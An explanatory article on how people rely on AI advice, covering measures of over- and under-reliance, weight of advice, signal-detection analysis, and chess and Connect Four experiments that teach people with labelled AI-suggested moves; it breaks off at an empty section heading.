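# When people follow AI advice: training with labelled game scenarios and the evidence on over- and under-reliance

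## What good reliance on advice is and how it is measured

People now make many decisions with a recommendation from a machine. A dermatologist examines a mole and sees a program's assessment of it, a court official reads a computed estimate of the chance that a defendant will be arrested again, and a chess player sees the move an engine recommends. The person usually makes the final decision. Following the machine would often correct a mistake the person was about to make, but would occasionally introduce one, so the result depends on which recommendations the person accepts. Psychologists who study judgement, engineers who study automation and computer scientists who study human–AI interaction have all run experiments on that choice, and their terms overlap and sometimes conflict.

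### One position and one suggested move

In one chess position, White has only a king on c2 and a pawn on c7, one step from promotion. Black has only a rook on d4 and a king in the corner, on a1. It is White's move, and a chess program suggests promoting the pawn to a rook.

The program is right to promote the pawn to a rook, though this looks like a bug to most casual players because a queen can do everything a rook does and more. If White promotes to a queen, Black gives check by moving the rook to c4. White must then capture the rook or lose the queen, and capturing it leaves Black with no legal move but not in check, which is stalemate, a draw. Promoting to a rook wins. The columnist who published the position in 1895 gave it as a draw, and Fernando Saavedra, a priest living in Glasgow and not a great player, found the winning move.

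Under-reliance is rejecting machine advice that is right, as when a player who meant to take a queen sees the suggestion to take the rook and takes the queen anyway. Over-reliance is following machine advice that is wrong, as when a player who has already spotted the rook takes the queen because a worse program suggests it. Appropriate reliance, which some researchers call calibrated reliance, is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It requires discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which differs from a general readiness to accept advice. A player who accepts all advice will take the rook in the first case and the queen in the second, without having judged which suggestion was right.

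A labelled game scenario is a game position with a suggested move and a label, from human experts or a game engine, showing whether that move is good. Experimenters can collect these scenarios into a teaching set, which participants study, with feedback, before the test. Ground-truth feedback means showing participants the correct answer after they make a decision.

Other terms describe habits rather than the single decisions covered so far. Algorithm aversion means using advice less because it comes from an algorithm, or abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err even though it outperforms the alternative. The term comes from forecasting experiments in the mid-2010s. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Automation bias means letting an automated aid replace one's own checking, so that its errors and omissions go unnoticed.

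Algorithm aversion, algorithm appreciation and automation bias are compatible. Aversion and appreciation both describe how people respond to the same advice from an algorithm and from a person, and the result can differ between a moral dilemma and a sales forecast. Automation bias involves no human adviser and is judged against what the person would have noticed unaided. A patient may discount a program's diagnosis because a program made it, while the patient's doctor, forty scans into a shift, may stop looking for anything the same program has not flagged. None of the three is an error in every case. Someone who discounts a poor algorithm's advice just because it comes from an algorithm has a bad reason for doing so, but will still avoid some over-reliance.

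### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

People's trust in a system does not always match how they use it, though researchers long treated measures of trust as a guide to use. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. Someone who generally trusts an adviser can also decide that a particular recommendation is mistaken.

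*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' answers on a scale of trust and intended reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendation. The two are related, but the answers account for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a program, and showed half of them which words had influenced the program's verdict. Average trust was nearly the same in both groups, at 4.40 on a seven-point scale with the highlighted words and 4.45 without them. But the share of wrong answers that people corrected after right advice was 39% with the highlights and 30% without, a difference on the edge of statistical significance that a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown.

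### The judge–adviser experiment

To see whether advice changed someone's mind, an experimenter has to know what the person thought beforehand. The standard design is the judge–adviser experiment, where the "judge" is the person who makes the decision. The judge first answers alone, then receives advice from another person, a group or an algorithm, and may revise the answer. Experimenters often pay judges for accuracy and sometimes ask them to rate their confidence at both stages.

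Agreement with advice is ambiguous unless the person also answered before seeing it. A player who promotes to a rook after seeing the program's suggestion may have followed it or found the move alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 collected an answer before showing the advice.

One limitation of this design is that committing to an answer before seeing the recommendation might make people more stubborn or more careful. Outside the laboratory, people usually see the case and the recommendation together. In one experiment on predicting rearrest, researchers tried both orders and saw no clear difference in accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and think that conclusion needs another look. The safest reading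 is therefore that the results describe people who have already committed to an answer.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, such as a distance or a price, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

If someone guesses that two cities are 300 km apart, is advised that the distance is 400 km and then answers 330 km, they have moved 30 of the 100 km towards the advice, so they gave it a weight of 0.3. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it.

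Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average of 0.39. They compare this with 0.5, on the reasoning that averaging two independent estimates usually beats either one, and conclude that people give their own opinion too much weight. The benchmark holds only if judge and adviser are about equally good. If both make independent errors that scatter evenly around the truth, the best weight is

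$$w^* = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + a^2}$$

where *s* is the typical size of the judge's errors and *a* that of the adviser's. Equal errors give 0.5. An adviser whose errors are half as large deserves 0.8, and one whose errors are twice as large deserves 0.2. A weight of 0.39 is therefore too low for some advisers and too high for others.

People respond to what they hear about the adviser. In the same meta-analysis, they moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. It is much less clear whether people respond to the actual quality of the advice, because Bailey and colleagues could establish how accurate the advice was for only 35% of their effects.

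The measure has other limitations. When a judge moves away from the advice, researchers typically record a zero, the same as for ignoring it, which raises the average. When the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined because its denominator is zero. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes, citing earlier work by Soll and Larrick, that a mean weight can suggest that people blend the two numbers when they are mixing strategies. Ten trials with a weight of 0.3 each have the same mean as three trials in which the judge fully adopts the advice and seven in which the judge ignores it, but the difference matters to anyone concerned about over-reliance.

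### A hundred yes-or-no cases

Many decisions have no halfway point, such as whether a review is fake or genuine, or whether a move is good or bad. The simplest measures for such tasks count agreement, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) presents two. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the machine's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the machine's answer. These measure how much people rely on the machine, but not whether they should.

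Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of good reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person changed to the right answer, among those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer, among those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. A perfect score is 1 on both.

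Suppose a person and an AI each judge 100 cases with two options per case. Both are right in 60, only the AI is right in 20, only the person is right in 10, and both are wrong in 10. Because there are only two options, they give the same wrong answer in those last 10 cases, so the advice confirms the person's mistake. The person in the final column switches to the AI's answer in half of the 20 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own answer in 7 of the 10 where only they are right.

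| Initial situation | Cases | Never follow | Always follow | Perfect discrimination | Person in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correct in total** | **100** | **70** | **80** | **90** | **77** |

The person's two scores, 0.5 and 0.7, seem respectable, and the advice raised their result from 70 to 77. But they would have done better by copying the AI's answer every time.

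Among cases where the person and the advice disagree, *h* is the share of right advice the person takes and *f* is the share of wrong advice the person takes. The total is then 70 + 20*h* − 10*f*. To beat blind following, *h* must exceed 0.5 + *f*/2. For example, someone who takes 30% of the wrong advice must take more than 65% of the right advice to do better than by following all of it.

The way researchers count errors can change whether people seem to rely on advice too much or too little. A common convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, compares only the final answer with the advice. It counts any wrong answer that matches the machine's as over-reliance, including the 10 cases where the person in the example was wrong from the start. That gives 13 cases of over-reliance and 10 of under-reliance, and a designer might conclude that people need to be more sceptical.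 If we count only the cases where the person initially disagreed with the machine, the figures are 3 and 10, and the person should have followed the advice more often. Guo and colleagues noticed the same contradiction in published experiments. People with AI help did worse than the AI alone, which points to too little reliance, but the researchers who ran the experiments blamed most of the loss on people accepting bad advice. Studies still differ in which convention they use.

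People in real studies behave much as in the example, but are more reluctant to change their answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 yes-or-no decisions from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. Right advice contradicted people's own answer in about 21% of cases, and they adopted it 34% of the time. Wrong advice contradicted their answer in about 13% of cases, and they kept their answer 80% of the time. Switching therefore raised their accuracy by roughly 7 percentage points and lowered it by 2 to 3, a net gain of 4 to 5. Always following the advice would have gained 21 points and lost 13, a net gain of 8.

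### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

A 34% uptake of right advice could mean that people cannot recognise good advice, or that they recognise it fairly well and are slow to act on any advice at all. Signal detection theory, developed for observers who must tell a signal from noise, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI systems and must catch inaccurate or unfair outputs. Berger and colleagues adapted their approach to advice. Following right advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, so the hit rate is *h* and the false-alarm rate is *f*. Then

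$$d' = z(h) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(h) + z(f)\,]$$

where *z* turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations. The first quantity, *d′*, measures discrimination, and it is zero when people follow right and wrong advice equally often. The second, *c*, measures reluctance: above zero the person leans towards rejecting advice, below zero towards accepting it.

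For the person in the example, *h* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.3, which gives a *d′* of about 0.52 and a *c* of about 0.26, indicating weak discrimination and mild reluctance. The averages from Berger and colleagues' ten datasets give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, indicating slightly weaker discrimination and much more reluctance.

The same arithmetic shows that people in the hotel-review experiment who saw no highlighted words switched at nearly the same rate whether the advice was right (30%) or wrong (28%). Their *d′*, computed from the group averages, is about 0.04. These people kept their own answers against 72% of the wrong advice, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that they could tell when the program was wrong, but they also kept their answers against 70% of the right advice. With the highlighted words, people switched for 39% of the right advice and 31% of the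 wrong advice, and *d′* was about 0.23, which is better but still small.

Their reluctance may have been sensible. The program was 86% accurate in general, but the experimenters chose the 16 test reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, making it no better than a coin flip. "Under-reliance" is therefore a harsh term for keeping one's own answer in this test.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how a score for appropriate reliance can rise just because people accept more advice, right or wrong. In that 2026 experiment, adding explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often without explanations (40.0%) as with them (37.7%), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. When right advice is common enough,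 accepting more advice of both kinds raises the score even if people get no better at spotting mistakes.

How ready to accept should a person be? The answer depends on the odds and the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for someone checking AI-assisted work for errors. Turned round to fit advice, it tells a person to follow when

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{evidence} \mid \text{advice right})}{\Pr(\text{evidence} \mid \text{advice wrong})} > \frac{\Pr(\text{wrong})}{\Pr(\text{right})} \times \frac{V_{\text{hold}} + C_{\text{follow}}}{V_{\text{follow}} + C_{\text{hold}}}$$

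The left side is the evidence in the case itself, such as a line of play that seems to refute the suggested move. The right side is the odds that contrary advice is wrong, multiplied by the stakes, where *V* is the value of rightly holding firm or rightly following and *C* is the loss from doing either wrongly. In the 100 cases, with equal stakes, the right side is 10/20, or one half, so the person should follow the advice unless the evidence against it is at least two to one.

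If the person in the example adopts that threshold but discriminates as weakly as before, then under the usual bell-curve assumptions they take 94% of the right advice and 86% of the wrong advice, and score 80.3. This is three points better than before and almost the same as following the advice blindly. Raising discrimination (*d′*) to 2, a large improvement, would bring the score to 85.7. Encouraging people to trust the machine more can therefore recover the first few points, but the rest has to come from telling good advice from bad.

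Whether people would gain more from accepting more advice or from better telling right advice from wrong depends on the task. In a dataset on fake reviews that Berger and colleagues examined, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so accepting more advice would have helped a lot. In another, on the sentiment of book reviews, people scored 88% alone and the AI 84%. People there were already close to neutral in their readiness to accept advice, and only better telling right advice from wrong could have improved their results much.

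Guo and colleagues make a similar separation using a different method. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from one's own, and the appropriate level as whatever a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would choose. They then calculate how well that decision-maker would have done if forced to accept exactly as many recommendations as the real participant did. In the 100-case example, the participant switched 13 times, and 13 perfectly chosen switches would have scored 83. Of the 13 points between 77 and 90, they would therefore attribute 7 to switching too seldom (reliance loss) and 6 to switching in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). The split depends partly on the method of calculation. Theirs attributes a larger share to readiness than the signal-detection calculation does, because it first assumes perfect discrimination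 and then counts the points lost by switching too seldom.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to an earlier experiment that used questions from the American law-school admission test. Participants had accepted the AI's answers somewhat too often, and the original investigators suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that nearly all the loss came from misjudging which recommendations to accept, and very little from accepting too many. Their main estimate inflates this discrimination loss because it assumes the ideal decision-maker knows more than anyone could, but they report that a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

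### The decision rule and the cost of checking

All these calculations use the rule that a person should follow advice when it is more likely to be right than their own answer on that case, allowing for the time and effort of checking.

"On this case" matters because a machine with a better overall record may still be the worse guide to a particular position. The comparison with one's own answer also matters, because when there are more than two options, advice can be worth following even if it is probably wrong. In a chess position with thirty legal moves, for example, a suggestion with a 40% chance of being best is worth taking over one's own idea with a 20% chance. With only two options, advice worth following over one's own answer is right more often than not.

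Checking advice takes time and effort, and the value of a check depends on what it might change. In the 100 cases, following every contrary recommendation is right two times in three. A check that always revealed the right answer would raise that to three in three, so it is worth up to a third of the value of a right answer. If contrary advice were right 95% of the time, the same check would be worth only a twentieth. People seem to weigh effort against benefit in a similar way. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that over-reliance falls when a mistake would have serious consequences, as with an unprofessional email to one's boss, and rises when little depends on the answer, as with judging the mood of a tweet. Some apparent automation bias may be a reasonable choice not to spend effort when the stakes are low.

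Some cases in which the person and the AI agree are also worth checking. In 10 of the 100 cases, both make the same mistake, and getting better at settling disagreements won't correct these errors. The two agree in 70 cases, so a conclusive check of an agreement would find an error one time in seven.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, and reports that attempts to achieve this by adding explanations have mostly failed. The definition seems demanding because it judges each decision by its outcome. Someone who follows a highly reliable adviser and meets one of its rare errors has over-relied, even though following the advice may have been the best decision available. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that someone could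 learn, from random errors, which nobody can spot in advance. If all of an AI's errors were random, the best policy would be to follow it always or never, depending on whether the AI or the person is right more often.

The standard for good reliance is less precise when tasks have no known answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes good reliance on language models in terms of advice that is "desirable or helpful", because much of what people ask these systems has no single correct answer. Games avoid this problem. In the position with the pawn on c7, a player who doubts the program can try promoting to a queen, find Black's check on c4 and see the stalemate, all within two moves.

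## Studying AI-suggested moves before a test: how the game experiments work

If people are poor at telling good advice from bad, practice might help. A researcher can show them game positions with an AI's suggested move, tell them which suggestions were good, and then test them on new positions. Several groups have run experiments close to this in chess, Connect Four and a purpose-built strategy game. But in most of them the AI's suggestions were always right and the researchers tested whether people played better afterwards, so the experiments are better evidence about learning from an AI than about catching its mistakes.

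### Why researchers use games

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used chess to study human error on a large scale in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. They chose chess because a very large number of decisions have been recorded, even skilled players find it hard, and computers have worked out the correct result for positions with six or fewer pieces on the board. From about 200 million amateur games and a million tournament games, they kept the decisions players made in these positions, which came to 24.6 million by amateurs and 880,000 by strong players.

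Some of these positions came up thousands of times, so the researchers could compare many players facing exactly the same decision. No hospital could show the same patient to thousands of doctors. Chess players also have an Elo rating, a number calculated from their past results. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

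which is about 0.91 for a 400-point advantage. An experimenter can use ratings to check that two groups started out equally strong, and to see whether teaching helped beginners more than experts.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, used Connect Four and Othello, partly because people learn the rules quickly. They also wanted puzzles that call for the same idea but have different best first moves, so someone who has only memorised the first answer will get the next puzzle wrong.

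### The steps of the design

As an illustration, take an invented study of whether club players can learn when to doubt a weak chess program. The researcher chooses 60 positions from real games, hard enough that club players sometimes go wrong. She runs the program on each one, records its suggested move and labels the suggestion good or bad. She then splits the positions at random into 20 for a first test, 20 for study and 20 for a final test. If she put the harder positions in the first test, scores would rise without anyone having learned anything. (Some researchers let an algorithm pick the study examples, but the test positions still need to be a fair sample.)

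In the first test, which gives the baseline, each player chooses a move, sees the program's suggestion and decides whether to switch. In the study phase, the players do the same with 20 new positions, but after each decision they learn whether the suggestion was good, and perhaps why. The final test uses the last 20 positions and gives no feedback, because feedback would keep teaching the players during the test.

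A second group takes both tests without the teaching, because people also improve by warming up. If the taught group goes from 11 correct decisions to 15 and the untaught group from 11 to 13, the teaching accounts for two of the four extra correct decisions. If the second group rests between the tests, the comparison mixes the effect of the labels with the effect of practising on 20 more positions. The second group can instead see the same positions and suggestions without labels, so that any difference comes from the labels.

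### Who decides that a move is good

Human experts can label a move and explain the label in words a student understands, but they make mistakes. The columnist who thought the position with the pawn on c7 was a draw would have labelled the winning move wrongly. People also admire moves for reasons other than strength. In *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024) trained a system to recognise moves that players call brilliant, with 79% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. When a strong engine rates two moves equally, the one that a weaker engine rates lower is more likely to be classified as brilliant by their system. Experts who label suggestions may also favour moves whose point is hard to see.

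Engines can label thousands of positions with little effort, but they give each move a numerical score, so somebody has to decide how far below the best move a suggestion must score before it counts as bad. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that an engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result, which makes it hard to call the second an error. They avoided this problem by using tablebases, complete solutions for positions with few pieces that computers build by working backwards from finished games. With a tablebase, a move is an error only if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The position with the pawn on c7 has four pieces, so a tablebase covers it, but most positions have too many pieces for this method.

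Researchers can also label moves by what happens afterwards in real games, because the engine's best move may be a poor choice for the person who has to play on. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people, because the advantage may depend on a long sequence of exact moves that most players won't find. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the engine's best move with a move chosen for how well a person was likely to play after it. Participants played the rest of the game from the position after the move. The researchers used only positions where simulations predicted an improvement of at least 20% from the second kind of move, so the results cannot show how often the choice matters in ordinary games.

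Outcome labels depend on the opponent. If most beginners overlook the check on c4, promoting to a queen will win many games and so be labelled a good move. Outcomes are also noisy, since people often lose after playing a good move, so each label must be based on many games. For teaching people to judge advice, it is probably best to use tablebase labels where they exist and engine labels elsewhere, with doubtful cases left out, and to have human experts write the reasons.

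When experts do the labelling, two of them should label the same positions separately to see whether they agree. The raw rate of agreement can mislead, because two people who call nearly everything good will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the experts agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each gave as many "good" and "bad" labels as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance.

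Suppose two experts label the same 20 suggestions. Each calls ten good and ten bad, and they agree on 18. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.8. Now suppose each calls 19 suggestions good and one bad, but they pick different bad ones. They again agree on 18, but they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is about −0.05. Despite agreeing on 90% of the labels, they disagree about which suggestion is bad, which is what the study needs the labels to show.

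Another measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of times both people applied a label by the number of times at least one did. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, had two people sort the same fifth of participants' written answers into 18 categories and reported over 80% agreement on this index. The index does not correct for chance, but it does expose disagreement about a rare label. It would be zero for the label "bad" in the second example.

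### How many of the suggestions should be wrong

Good AI systems make few mistakes, which makes it hard to teach people to spot them. If an AI errs once in 20 moves, a random set of 20 suggestions contains one mistake on average, and about 36% of such sets contain none. A researcher will therefore be tempted to make half of the suggestions bad.

Suppose participants learn from such a set that giving up a piece is a warning sign. In this example, eight in ten bad suggestions give up a piece, compared with two in ten good ones.

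| | Bad suggestions | Good suggestions | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study set of 20, half bad | 10, of which 8 have the sign | 10, of which 2 have the sign | 8 of 10 |
| 200 moves in actual use | 10, of which 8 have the sign | 190, of which 38 have the sign | 8 of 46 |

A participant who rejects every suggestion with the sign does well in the study set. In actual use, the same habit is right on 160 of 200 suggestions, while accepting everything is right on 190. Suggestions with the sign are more likely to be bad, but the participant has learned the wrong overall odds of a bad suggestion. These are 1 to 1 in the study set and 1 to 19 in use, so the participant overestimates them by a factor of nineteen and rejects too many good suggestions.

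The actual harm depends on how often the AI is wrong when it disagrees with the player, which may be more than once in twenty. A strong player will already have found most of the AI's good moves, so its mistakes make up a larger share of the disagreements. Even so, few players would face an AI that is wrong in half of them. The researcher can tell participants the real error rate, or end the training with a series of suggestions that are wrong at that rate.

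The final test has the same problem. In the hotel-review experiment, the program was wrong far more often in the test than in general, so people who had learned to trust it would have scored badly. Reporting the numbers of good and bad suggestions people accepted separately helps, because readers can then work out the result for any error rate.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing chess against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses but people do not, and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

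The researchers first searched the network's internal activity for patterns that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines it rejected. Each pattern, which they call a concept, came with positions that illustrate it. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

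Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers fixed the study time because the players had little time available. They didn't tell the players which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were.

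In one opening position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 first. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. White has taken two moves to reach e3 instead of one, but the pawn on h6 has weakened the cover around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards.

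The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the number of puzzles each grandmaster solved:

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| **All four** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

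The preprint gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which matches 7 out of 16 rather than 7 out of 15. With either total, that grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before, and the other three solved five, three and two more.

These are small numbers, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts they taught, stayed level on three and fell on two. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. By the usual formula, 13 whole-number changes with this average and this mix of rises and falls must have a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the gain, but the evidence is much weaker than the published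 standard error suggests.

The larger problem is that the study had no control group. The grandmasters might have improved just from solving a second batch of similar puzzles. Or they might have learned only that the answers tend to be strange, and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this second possibility, though they think it less likely for players who look for unusual ideas anyway. They did run a controlled comparison on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from that concept's puzzles than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. It would be hard to recruit world champions as a control group, but each grandmaster could have taken a second test on concepts they had not studied.

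The study gave grandmasters credit only if they found AlphaZero's move for the right reason. Under this scoring, AlphaZero could never be wrong, and a grandmaster who copied it completely would have had a perfect score. The study measured learning from the AI, as do the much larger records of how Go professionals changed their play after AlphaGo. It did not measure whether anyone could detect the AI's errors.

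### Hints with and without reasons

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, did include an untaught group. They recruited 68 people online who knew the rules of chess, and analysed the results of 60 after removing those who missed a day or won every game. Each person played nine short endgames a day for three days against Stockfish, a leading chess engine that always made its best reply. The first three and last three games of each day were tests without help. The groups differed in the middle three:

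- One group got no help.
- One saw the engine's best move highlighted on the board.
- One also saw a written reason that a program had derived from the engine's scoring, such as the safety of the king.
- One saw reasons that could also draw on facts the researchers had added, such as that the move gave check or led to checkmate.

All the highlighted moves were the engine's first choice, and people who got help saw about 18 of them a day.

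Neither highlighting the best move nor adding reasons from the engine's scoring gave a detectable advantage over no help. The group whose reasons included the extra facts won more than both the group without help and the group with highlights alone. It also chose moves that the engine ranked higher than those of the group without help, but not detectably higher than those of the group with highlights alone.

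The experiment does not establish that the extra facts made the difference, because the groups with and without them did not differ significantly. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit from the highlights. People's own sense of progress was a poor guide. On the first day, those who saw the fullest reasons already rated their improvement higher than the unaided group rated theirs, although the groups' results showed no difference.

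In a follow-up, *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) used Connect Four, with 75 participants in five groups. Some saw only the move the AI was about to play, and others saw how that move's value compared with the alternatives. Two groups got reasons based on ideas a player would recognise, supplied by either experts or a program. The researchers report that the program's reasons helped people understand the game and improve their scores.

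*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared useful and empty reasons for recommended chess moves. Participants practised on up to ten puzzles about two tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once, and in a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. During practice, people who chose a wrong move saw the recommended one. One group saw only the move, another also saw an empty reason, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third also saw a useful reason, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Participants then tried up to five puzzles alone.

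The score for a puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so a perfect two-move solution in 30 seconds scored 0.129. People who had seen useful reasons averaged 0.126 in practice and 0.129 in the test. With empty reasons, the average fell from 0.130 to 0.102, and with no reasons it fell from 0.119 to 0.110. In the test, useful reasons were significantly better than empty ones but not significantly better than no reasons. The researchers dropped 44% of the test attempts because people had not finished, had taken over five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. They dropped nearly the same share in each group, so the exclusions probably did not create the difference.

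Both chess experiments suggest that people learn little from just seeing the right move. Neither clearly shows that giving reasons works better than showing the right move alone. Shymanski and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, while Das and Chernova found one in games won but not in the quality of moves.

Li and colleagues let people ask for whatever help they wanted. In the first experiment, 139 people solved a Connect Four puzzle with a chat assistant that had access to the best move, and then a related one alone. In the second, 111 people did the same in Othello with two further puzzles. Those who thought aloud to the assistant tended to do better alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked it outright for the answer tended to do worse (−0.22). These are only correlations, and people who already understood the game may have had more thoughts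 to share.

### Predicting the AI's next choice

The Oregon State University study by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested whether people could learn to predict what an AI would do. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which an AI-controlled tank had to attack one of four objects on a map. The AI had learned by trial and error to maximise its score. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

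The 124 participants were students from outside computer science. At each of 14 decision points, they predicted which object the AI would attack and then saw what it did. A control group saw only the action and its consequences. A second group also saw maps of which features most affected the AI's calculations, a third saw bars that broke down the points the AI predicted for each option, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. Because participants saw the AI's action after each prediction, their accuracy should have risen over the session if they were learning to predict it.

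Accuracy didn't rise in any group and depended mostly on the situation. At four of the decision points, at least three-quarters of the control group predicted the AI's move correctly without any explanation. At another, 77% of all participants were wrong because they expected the AI to attack an enemy tank that was threatening a friend. At some points, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. The group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy at three points, apparently because they were trying to use everything on the screen. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined.

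The explanations did help people describe the AI. When participants wrote afterwards about how it made decisions, those who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group. The predictions may have been a harsh test. There were only fourteen decisions, and the researchers had chosen them for variety, so what people learned from one might not apply to the next.

Eight of the 124 participants, all of whom had seen the bars, also pointed out a flaw in the AI without being asked to look for mistakes. The AI predicted large penalties for harming its friends even when it was choosing to attack an enemy, because it had sometimes hit friends at random during training.

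### Testing the judgement of advice

The three abilities in these experiments overlap. A player who can see the check on c4 will reject the promotion to a queen whoever suggests it, so better play should lead to better judgement of advice. But someone who can predict an AI's next move may not know whether it is good. To test judgement directly, researchers have to include bad suggestions and record which ones people accept.

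| Study | What people did in the test | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues | Looked for AlphaZero's move in new puzzles | Play, scored by agreement with the AI |
| Das and Chernova | Played new endgames without help | Play |
| Shymanski and colleagues | Solved new puzzles without help | Play |
| Li and colleagues | Played related puzzles without help | Play |
| Anderson, Dodge and colleagues | Named the object the AI would attack | Prediction of the AI |

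Some recent experiments look similar but give the help during the test. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), participants worked through 30 puzzles, some with no advice and some with an on-screen strategy written by a person or a language model. This measures how well people play while they can see the advice, but not whether they would remember any of it.

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) comes closer to testing judgement. Participants played two practice games and then six games with recommendations from several AI advisers. After each game, they described from memory the situations in which they thought each adviser had been wrong. However, the practice games only introduced them to the game, and recalling when an adviser seemed wrong is a different task from rejecting a bad move when it appears on the board.

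## Teaching people where an AI fails with selected examples

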